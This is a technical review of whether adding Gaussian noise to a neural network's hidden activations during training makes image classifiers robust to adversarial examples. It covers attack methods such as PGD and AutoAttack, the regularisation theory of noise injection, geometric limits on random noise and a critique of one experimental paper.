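# Training-time activation noise as a defence against adversarial examples: what the evidence shows across datasets and noise levels

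## Activation noise, adversarial attacks and how robustness is measured

Training with activation noise means adding random numbers, usually Gaussian with mean zero, to the signals that pass between a neural network's layers. Practitioners have long used such noise as a regulariser, to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, and it requires almost no extra computation. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies it. The question is whether activation noise during ordinary training on clean data makes a network harder to fool in this way, how the effect depends on the amount of noise, and how much the noise reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

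Most of the experiments use standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs 32 pixels square, in ten or a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

### The noisy layer

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each result. The outputs are the layer's activations. In symbols, layer k computes h_k = φ(W_k h_{k−1}), where h_0 is the input image. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Training computes the loss on labelled images and adjusts the weights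 to lower it.

A noisy layer hands on a disturbed version of its activations:

h′ = h + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Each entry of η is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The program draws a new η each time it processes an image. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) write the layer this way in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, with a separate σ for each layer. They also point out that multiplying activations by random numbers is the same as adding noise that scales with the activation, so a unit at 5 receives five times the noise of a unit at 1. Adding noise to the pixels instead of a hidden layer is called Gaussian augmentation, a related method that has been studied more.

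### When the noise is on

Papers on "noise injection" often blur three set-ups that call for different tests.

Training-only noise is switched off when training ends, so the deployed network is deterministic and always gives the same answer for the same image. Any robustness it has must therefore come from its weights.

Other designs keep the noise on after training and draw new noise for each prediction. The weights have adapted to the noise, but because the deployed network is random, it may give different predictions for the same image on two tries.

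One can also add noise only at test time, to a network trained without it. The weights have not adapted to the noise, so any protection comes from the randomness itself.

The distinction matters because a network can survive an attack for two reasons. Its weights may have changed so that fewer adversarial examples exist near each image, or the examples may still exist but randomness disrupts the attacker's search for them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes the second outcome as the usual one for defences that inject noise: the attack weakens and the robustness is only apparent. Training-only noise is not open to this particular suspicion, because the noise is switched off before the attack. It is the main interest here, and the comparisons are networks with noise still active during the attack and networks that combine noise with adversarial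 training, which generates new adversarial examples at each step and trains the network on them.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the network assigns it to another class, if z is still a valid image, and if the distance between x and z is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. It means nothing until someone says how to measure distance, and two measures dominate:

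- The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the image. A budget of 8/255, standard on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker may spread an L2 budget thinly or spend it on a few pixels.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every value by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 changes the image by about 1.74 in L2 norm, whereas the usual L2 budget on the same dataset is 0.5. Robust accuracy under one norm therefore cannot be compared directly with robust accuracy under the other.

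*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes work because networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs and every weight has size m. An attacker who moves each input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by about 1.7m. Random noise therefore hardly ever resembles the attack, even when it is as large in every pixel. In a control experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with random pixel noise as large as the attacker's budget. Their attack caused errors on 89.4% of images after training without noise, and on 86.2% or 90.4% after training with it, depending on the type of noise. This experiment tested pixel noise, and any expectation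 that hidden-layer noise does better would need a separate explanation.

### White-box attacks: PGD and AutoAttack

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats this kind of attacker as the right default, following the principle from cryptography that security should not rely on keeping the method secret.

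Knowing the weights lets the attacker compute a gradient, this time with respect to the pixels: for each pixel, the direction that makes the loss larger. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel once, by the whole budget, in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard for the L-infinity norm, one step reads

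x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

where y is the correct label, α the step size and Π the projection back into the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back to the edge any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and keep all values within the valid range.
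5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then look at the network's answer.

Suppose a pixel has the value 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the search starts from the original value and the gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 128 after four steps, and the projection keeps it there.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under an attack. If a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and the attack breaks 5,000 of those, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack and is only an upper limit, because a better attack may break more images. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8%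 under twenty.

PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, which make it almost certain of its answer. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all the logits by a constant makes the attack work again without changing any of the network's answers. This is a case of gradient obfuscation, in which misleading gradients weaken an attack and make the network look more robust than it is. The network was deterministic, so switching off the noise after training does not by itself rule out the problem.

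Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run together without hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On the network with the large logits, accuracy was 79.67% under the self-adjusting PGD with the usual loss and 40.22% under the full set. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from published defences, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Many papers on noise report robust accuracy from PGD alone, and those figures are probably too high.

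### Black-box attacks and random networks

A black-box attacker cannot see the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own network and tries them on the target, which often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same images. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends many altered images to the target and uses the class probabilities it returns to choose the next alteration. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class and searches along the boundary where that class changes.

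Live noise complicates both kinds of attack. Each noise draw gives a different gradient, so an attacker using a single draw may step in a poor direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore averages the gradient over many draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), research on random defences now has to include checks that obfuscation does not explain the result.

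The attacker in these tests knows the distribution of the noise but cannot know the next draw. Carlini and colleagues consider it fair to keep the draw secret, like a cryptographic key. They would not accept as a secret one fixed random vector added to every output, since an attacker could work it out from a few queries. Robust accuracy also means something different for a random network, which may classify an image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) restricts the kinds of network it admits partly for this reason.

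### Why σ = 0.1 is not one quantity

The effect of activation noise depends on its size relative to the activations. If a hidden unit outputs 2.0 and the next layer multiplies that by 0.5, the unit contributes 1.0. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the unit's output gives that contribution a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5%. If the unit uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten doesn't change the network's answers when there is no noise. The unit now outputs 20 and still contributes 1.0, but noise with σ = 0.1 gives the contribution a standard deviation of only 0.005, or 0.5%.

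Networks can learn this workaround on their own during training. Goodfellow and colleagues applied adversarial perturbations to hidden layers and found that networks with unbounded activations responded by making those activations very large. Their perturbations were not Gaussian, but a network trained with Gaussian noise can do the same. Noise with a fixed σ may therefore be severe in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) but mild by the last.

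Normalisation layers can limit a network's ability to make the noise relatively smaller by enlarging its activations, depending on where the noise is added. These layers rescale activations to a standard spread, usually a standard deviation of one, and then apply a learned multiplier. Noise added between these two steps keeps a fixed ratio to the signal, so σ = 0.1 is a tenth of the usual spread in any network. The ratio depends on the multiplier's size if the noise is added after it, and on the preceding weights if the noise is added before the layer.

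The total noise also depends on how many layers add it. If each layer passed noise along at unchanged strength, independent noise at σ = 0.1 in each of sixteen layers would add up to a standard deviation of 0.1 × √16 = 0.4, four times that from a single layer. Real layers amplify or damp the noise they receive, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

Papers also report noise levels in different quantities. Some give the variance, σ², so a reported value of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 0.32. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the average variance per activation. Its main network uses the tanh function, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1, so its variance of 2.0 means the noise has a standard deviation larger than any value a unit can produce. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian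 Input Masking* (2026) states the noise relative to the signal, replacing each input x with x(1 + κZ), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. This noise is applied to the input rather than to a hidden layer, but the notation has the advantage that making the signal larger does not make the noise relatively smaller.

| Source | Quantity given | Place of the noise | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
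| Camuto and colleagues | variance, 0.1 to 4.0 | every layer except the last | 0.32 to 2.0 |
| Preble and colleagues | variance per activation, 0.25 to 2.0 | one hidden layer | 0.5 to 1.41 |
| *Gaussian Input Masking* | ratio κ, for example 0.2 | input | 20% of each input value |

Within one study that uses one architecture, a larger σ means more added noise. The useful figure for comparing studies is σ divided by the typical size of the activations at the end of training. Without this ratio, a claim that a particular σ is best applies only to the network tested.

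### What a fair test reports

A test of a defence should report clean accuracy first, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless where attacks are rare. It should then report robust accuracy at several budgets. Carlini and colleagues explain that these results also help check whether the attack works, since accuracy should fall as the budget grows and eventually reach chance level. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image plain grey, so if a network still scores well there, the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues add that an attack may be failing if a one-step attack beats PGD, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

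The curve should be compared with two others. One is for an undefended network with the same architecture and training but no noise. Such networks usually lose most of their accuracy under attack. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network, for example, fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM. This baseline also shows how much accuracy the defence loses on clean images, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) finds that robustness papers rarely include it. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks, it reports an average loss of 7.6 percentage points in clean accuracy compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture.

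The other comparison is with an adversarially trained network, because a network that collapses under attack is easy to beat. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.16, PGD reduced the accuracy of Preble and colleagues' noiseless network to 0%, while a network with noise shaped to match the attack's effect on its activations kept 35%. This is a large gain over no defence, but at a budget of 0.1 the same kind of noise gave 57% accuracy and adversarial training gave 74%.

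Recent work provides baselines for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. An undefended ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, reaches 93.02% clean accuracy in Bunzel's tables. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same architecture with standard adversarial training reaches 85.04% clean accuracy, 49.12% under twenty-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The most robust network in Bunzel's survey, which is much larger and also adversarially trained, reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

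## What theory predicts about noise in hidden layers

Each draw of noise pushes the activations in a random direction, but over many draws the noise acts like an extra term in the training loss. The form of that term shows which parts of a network the noise can make less sensitive. Random noise of any kind can give only limited protection against a deliberate attack, according to a separate geometric argument.

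### The hidden penalty

Fix an image, its label and the weights, and let L(h) be the loss as a function of the activations h at the noisy layer. Adding noise η changes the loss to L(h + η). For small η, a Taylor expansion gives

L(h + η) = L(h) + ηᵀ∇L + ½ ηᵀ(∇²L)η + higher terms

Here ∇L holds the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations, and ∇²L, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which measure curvature. Now average over the noise. Every entry of η has mean zero, so the term with ∇L vanishes. In the curvature term, the product η_i·η_j averages to zero for two different units, because their noise is independent, and to σ² for a unit paired with itself. Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, and the sum of a diagonal is called the trace:

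E[L(h + η)] = L(h) + (σ²/2)·tr(∇²L) + terms of order σ⁴

The third-order terms cancel because the Gaussian is symmetric. Training with noise therefore minimises, on average, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature at the noisy layer, and doubling σ quadruples the penalty.

The simplest example has one hidden unit, h = v·x, an output w·h, and the squared loss ½(wh − t)² for a target t. The second derivative with respect to h is w², so the penalty is σ²w²/2, which is exact in this case. Noise on the hidden unit is therefore equivalent to weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) applied to the outgoing weight w. The penalty does not depend on the incoming weight v.

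### From input noise to every layer

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out this expansion for noise on the input. With squared loss and an output y, the curvature splits into the squared slope, (∂y/∂x)², and the product of the error and the network's own curvature, (y − t)·∂²y/∂x². This product can be negative, so minimising the whole expression directly might drive it down without limit. Bishop showed that the product hardly matters at the solution, because a flexible network with plenty of data predicts the average target for each input, and the error y − t then averages to almost zero. That leaves the squared slope, which is never negative and belongs to the family of Tikhonov regularisers, which penalise functions that are not smooth. The result holds only for small noise.

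The same reasoning applies to a hidden layer, because the part of the network above it is itself a network with h as its input. The slopes are then measured with respect to h. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, studied a related case by adding noise to the hidden units of autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. The network computes h, so training can change it, whereas the images in Bishop's setting stay fixed.

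Camuto and colleagues derived the penalty for a deep network with noise at every layer except the output:

R = ½ Σ_k σ_k² · tr(J_kᵀ H J_k), averaged over the training images

The Jacobian J_k contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each activation in layer k, and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. The sum starts at k = 0, which is the input image. For squared loss, H is the identity matrix, and R becomes Bishop's penalty applied once per layer.

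To first order, the noise at layer k is the fresh noise added there plus the noise from the layer below multiplied by layer k's slopes. Suppose two successive layers each receive independent noise with σ = 0.1, and the step between them doubles its input. The first layer's noise reaches the second with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. The noise in the logits is, to first order, the sum of J_k·η_k over all layers, where η_k is the noise added at layer k and J_k is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to that layer's activations. Because the variances of independent noise add, each layer contributes a separate term. The exact version also has higher-order terms in which noise from different layers interacts, and Camuto and colleagues collect these in a remainder.

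Classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss, which changes H. Its diagonal entry for a class with predicted probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The penalty therefore gives most weight to images with uncertain predictions and fades as predictions become confident. Bishop's cross-entropy formula contains the same factor when written in terms of the slopes of the logits. Goodfellow and colleagues described a similar fading in adversarial training of logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, where the effective penalty on the weights can disappear once predictions are confident enough. A network can thus lower R by enlarging its logits or by becoming flatter, but only flattening could make it more robust.

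R approximates the effect of noise on real training fairly well, at least early on. In six-layer networks, 256 units wide, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4.0, Camuto and colleagues found that R was larger than the remainder for all 250 random initialisations they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house prices. It stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks trained with R in place of noise had almost the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise of variance 0.1. These checks provide less evidence about large σ late in training, where an expansion for small noise is least reliable.

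The average also omits the randomness left in each weight update, which arises because a real training step uses a single draw of the noise. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* that this randomness is skewed and heavy-tailed even when the injected noise is Gaussian, so very large updates occur more often than a Gaussian would allow. They proved in a mathematical model of training that such randomness can draw the weights away from the minima of the loss. Consistent with this, dense and convolutional networks in their experiments did worse when trained with actual noise than when trained with the averaged penalty alone. Some of the clean accuracy lost to noise may therefore bring no gain in smoothness.

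### What the penalty reaches

Each Jacobian J_k covers only the path from layer k to the output, so a layer's slopes enter the penalty once for every noise source before it. In a network with six layers of weights and noise everywhere, including on the image, the last layer's slopes appear in six terms and the first layer's appear only in the term for noise on the image. If the image receives no noise, R does not directly limit the first layer. Camuto and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained ReLU networks, where the weights became smaller from layer to layer towards the output.

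An attacker changes pixels, so what matters is the sensitivity of the logits to the image, J_0. This equals J_k·A, where J_k is the sensitivity of the logits to layer k and A is the sensitivity of layer k to the image. Noise at layer k reduces J_k but does not constrain A, so it may do little to reduce J_0. In the one-unit network, the sensitivity to the input is w·v and the penalty is σ²w²/2. Changing w from 1 to 0.1 and v from 1 to 10 cuts the penalty a hundredfold but leaves the output for every input, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. Noise on the input would add a penalty proportional to (w·v)², which this change cannot reduce.

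Camuto and colleagues are more hopeful. To first order, they note, the distance from an image to the nearest error is at least

(gap between the top two logits) / (√2·‖J_0‖)

where ‖J_0‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. They then argue that noise at each layer should shrink J_0 by shrinking J_k. But the inequality behind this step, ‖J_0‖ ≤ ‖J_k‖·‖A‖, gives a smaller J_0 only if A does not grow to compensate. The numerator matters too: dividing all the logits by ten makes J_0 ten times smaller and moves no decision boundary.

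Their measurements are encouraging but inconclusive. Two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with noise at all layers, including the image, had smaller values of J_0 than networks with noise on the image alone. Their accuracy also fell more slowly as random noise was added to the test images. However, no network in the comparison had noise only in its hidden layers, and the test didn't involve an adversarial attack.

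### Escape by rescaling

A network can weaken fixed noise without changing its outputs by rescaling its activations and weights, and the exchange between v and w is a small example. If activations grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink tenfold, J_k falls by a factor of ten, and noise with σ = 0.1 has the effect that σ = 0.01 had before. Goodfellow and colleagues saw unbounded hidden units grow in this way, though under adversarial perturbations rather than random noise.

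Direct evidence with Gaussian noise comes from research on analogue computer chips, whose calculations are noisy. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) trained small image classifiers with noise at one layer at a time and measured how much noise each network could tolerate. Some of the networks used batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations across a batch of images. One network was a LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, its average weights in the layers they examined grew to between 13 and 51 times those in a version with all weights confined to between −1 and 1. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was 0.6 to 1.7.

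Normalisation allows this growth because the noise enters before it, even though normalisation is supposed to stop activations from growing, as *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) describes. Suppose a layer's output has a standard deviation of 1 and receives noise with σ = 0.1 before normalisation. Multiplying the layer's weights by ten raises the output's standard deviation to 10 but leaves the noise at 0.1. Normalisation then divides both by about ten, which leaves a signal of 1 and noise of 0.01, so no later layer has to adjust. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) states that with normalisation after every trainable layer, rescaling the weights does not change what the network computes. Without normalisation, larger weights in one layer disturb all later layers unless the weights in those layers shrink to compensate, which is probably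 why Borras and colleagues saw so little growth in networks without it.

Borras and colleagues found that tolerance to noise added after the standardisation levelled off around a fixed value, because the signal could no longer grow. An activation function with a ceiling, such as tanh, also limits the signal, however large the incoming weights. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with saturating units of this kind, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. Multiplicative noise grows with the activation, so scaling up the signal brings no benefit. But Borras and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation could tolerate this noise in another way. At some layers the activations split into two clusters, one of them near zero, and with this on-off code the networks lost at most ten percentage points of CIFAR-10 accuracy under multiplicative noise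 with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰. All of these results concern tolerance to noise, and none of the networks was tested against an attack.

Even with normalisation, earlier layers can amplify an attack far beyond the noise, because normalisation controls only how much a unit varies across ordinary images. Suppose the strength of a fine pixel pattern varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 0.01. A unit that multiplies it by 100 has a standard deviation of 1, which normalisation allows. An attacker who strengthens the pattern by 0.1 moves that unit by 10, which is 100 times the standard deviation of noise with σ = 0.1. Normalisation may even make networks more vulnerable. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) found that a single batch-normalised layer was enough to make a network severely vulnerable.

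### Why random noise resembles an attack so little

Even a penalty that reached every layer would be limited by the input's high dimension, because the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues add that in many cases the noise lowers the loss, giving the network an easier example to learn from.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put the relationship into a formula. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a clean image and lies at L2 distance d from it. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies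 is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original. A deliberate change less than one-twentieth that length causes an error, even though the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

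A common L∞ attack budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. For a flat boundary to be that far away, the formula requires the network to misclassify no more than 1% of inputs under noise with σ of about 0.75.

| Attack budget on CIFAR-10 | Largest L2 length | σ at which the error rate must be 1% |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
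| L∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 |

The L∞ rows describe the worst case, in which every pixel matters equally to the boundary. If the pixels' weights instead follow a Gaussian distribution, the attacker's reach falls by about a fifth, and the required σ for 8/255 drops to about 0.6. This is still far more noise than networks can handle. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a large CIFAR-10 network at the same pixel noise, and its accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. The formula applies to each image separately, and some images are much easier than the average, but an average error of 38% at σ = 0.25 makes an error of 1% at 0.75 unlikely.

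Larger distances at a modest σ would require error rates too small for training to measure. With σ = 0.1, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to Φ(−5), about three errors in ten million draws. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, or about 200 noise draws per image. The loss rewards confident answers as well as correct ones, so the boundary can move beyond the sampled points, but the sampled errors don't force it out to five standard deviations.

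The formula also applies to a hidden layer, with one more step. If the boundary is flat in the space of h, noise with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate again give a distance to the boundary of 0.23, now measured in activations. Dividing by the amplification of the layers below gives the distance in pixel space. If those layers stretch the attacker's change tenfold, the attacker needs an L2 change of only 0.023 in the image. The free early layers and the dimension problem therefore compound each other.

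Earlier geometric work had reached a similar conclusion. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes an artificial linear problem with 2,500 dimensions in which random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as the worst-case perturbation to cause errors. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the decision boundary is roughly √n times as far away in a random direction as at its nearest point, where n is the number of input dimensions, provided that the boundary curves little enough. By their analysis, an attacker who can search freely within a random subspace with 1% of the input dimensions can find an error at about ten times the minimum distance. In LeNet and VGG networks (the latter are larger convolutional networks for ImageNet), the measured distances for attackers limited to random subspaces were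 within 10% of the prediction on average. Even a limited search can therefore find much smaller harmful perturbations than random noise does, and Gaussian noise during training involves no search.

### Where the flat-boundary formula holds

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the two values lay close to the line the formula predicts. Training on noisy pixels, at noise levels up to σ = 0.4, improved both noise tolerance and distance to the nearest error, but improved noise tolerance more. Adversarial training improved distance more. The comparisons are limited because PGD may miss the closest error, so the true distances could be shorter, and because the search stopped at an L2 distance of 1.

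Single images can fit the prediction less closely. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, because a different boundary was closer. Some of Ford and colleagues' two-dimensional slices through image space also show boundaries that are clearly not flat.

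Adversarially trained networks depart furthest from the formula. On CIFAR-10, their errors lie farther from the clean image than their performance in noise would suggest. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resists small L∞ changes, but it scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier researchers had found that this network learned to threshold each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. A network can therefore be robust without performing well in noise. Ford and colleagues also cite a bound that does not assume a flat boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Under this bound, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for any classifier. The bound does not limit the distance from the clean image, which can be greater if the boundary is suitably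 curved.

The formula also gives a simple way to check claimed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. If training-only activation noise moves the boundary outwards, accuracy on noisy images should usually rise along with robust accuracy. If accuracy rose under PGD but not on noisy images, that would be a reason to examine the attack more closely.

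### Predictions for the experiments

Noise applied only during training should help against small perturbations and fail against large ones. Gains at L∞ budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, or at L2 budgets well below 0.5, would be consistent with the geometric argument. High robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would not be, and would suggest either that the decision boundary is far from flat or that the attack failed.

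Robustness should increase with the noise level σ, at first roughly in proportion to σ², but only if the activations do not grow too. The size of the noise relative to the activations at the end of training should therefore predict robustness better than σ does.

Clean accuracy should fall as σ rises. A flatter network has more trouble separating images that look alike but belong to different classes, and the randomness of the updates lowers accuracy further. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet tests with pixel noise, accuracy fell gently, from 75.9% without noise to 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and 72.4% at σ = 0.8. There is no reason to expect the same numbers for noise in hidden layers, because its σ is in different units.

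The choice of layer should matter a good deal. Noise in an early layer penalises almost the whole network, whereas noise in the last hidden layer constrains only the final weights, so the layers below can still amplify the attack. Consistent with this, Goodfellow and colleagues' best results from adversarially perturbing hidden layers never involved the last one. If late noise protected as well as early noise, the penalty R would be the wrong explanation for the gain.

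## Experiments with noise only during training

Few researchers have added noise to a network's hidden layers during training, switched it off and then attacked the network. *May the Noise be with you* (Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. Networks trained with more noise resisted PGD, the strongest attack reported in the paper, better. Experiments that add noise to the pixels are less direct, but some include longer attacks and better baselines.

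### Noise before the first activation

Arous and colleagues model Gaussian noise on the output of the first convolution, just before the ReLU. They calculate how the noise would spread through the network, without sampling it, and include its size at the output in the loss. After training, they set σ to zero and use the weights in an ordinary deterministic network.

The calculation follows a mean and a variance for every unit:

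1. In a linear or convolutional layer, each output is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, which is again Gaussian.
2. A ReLU cuts off the negative part, so its output is no longer Gaussian, and the method substitutes a Gaussian that is close to it. A positive mean passes through with its variance. A mean between −3σ and 0 becomes zero and keeps its variance. Below −3σ, both become practically zero.
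3. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region, keeps the largest mean.

With σ = 0.5, for example, a unit with mean 2 keeps its mean and its variance of 0.25. A unit with mean −1 gets mean 0 and variance 0.25, and a unit with mean −2 gets mean 0 and variance 0, because −2 is below −1.5. In every case the new mean is the value the unit would have had without noise. The means therefore exactly match the activations of the network that will later be deployed, and the noise affects training only through the variances.

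For n classes with correct class k, the loss is

Loss = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − μ_i)² − (1/(n−1)) Σ_{i≠k} P(Y_k > Y_i)

Here Y_i is the noisy logit of class i, with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and y_i is its target. The squared error pulls the mean logits towards their targets. The other term rewards the network when the correct logit is likely to beat each rival despite the noise:

P(Y_k > Y_i) = Φ( (μ_k − μ_i) / √(σ_k² + σ_i²) )

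If the correct logit leads by 1 and both logits have a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that it stays ahead is 92%. Doubling both standard deviations lowers this to 76%. The network can get back to 92% by doubling the lead or by halving the noise that reaches the logits. Only halving the noise makes the network less sensitive. The squared error discourages doubling the lead because it penalises logits that overshoot their targets.

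It is unclear how well the method rewards lower sensitivity, because the paper contradicts itself about the variances. It states that they depend only on σ, but a weight w multiplies the variance of its input by w². If training ignored this effect, the network could not reduce the noise at its output, and the loss would reward only larger leads. The gradient formula for the last layer does include the effect, so the statement is probably too strong.

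### What the PGD curves show

The MNIST network was a LeNet-5, and the CIFAR-10 network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. On both datasets, accuracy under PGD was higher than the baseline's and rose with σ. Arous and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of accuracies, and do not give the number of steps in their description of the attack. The trend matches the prediction that a larger σ should help, but it comes from two small networks under one kind of attack, without AutoAttack.

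The noisy networks also trained with an unusual loss, which may account for part of their total gain over the baseline. A fair control would use the same loss with σ close to zero. The rise with σ still suggests that the noise contributes something.

On MNIST, clean accuracy fell as σ rose. Arous and colleagues compare this decline with the one that adversarial training causes as its budget grows, but say they do not intend a quantitative comparison. Their conclusion describes robust models "without accuracy drop", but the measured decline is better evidence. Their abstract describes the robustness as similar to that of adversarial training, but the paper reports no robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network to support this.

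They also made σ a trainable parameter. In a LeNet-5 that started at σ = 1.9, the noise level settled at 0.7, or at 0.79 when the loss included a reward for more noise. The starting value made no particular difference. If noise only hindered training, one would expect the optimiser to remove it.

The loss could produce a nonzero σ for reasons that have little to do with robustness. More noise lowers the probability that the correct logit wins when an image is correctly classified, but raises it from near zero towards one half when the image is misclassified. A nonzero σ can therefore be a compromise between the two groups of images. Arous and colleagues do not report how the network with the learned σ performs under attack.

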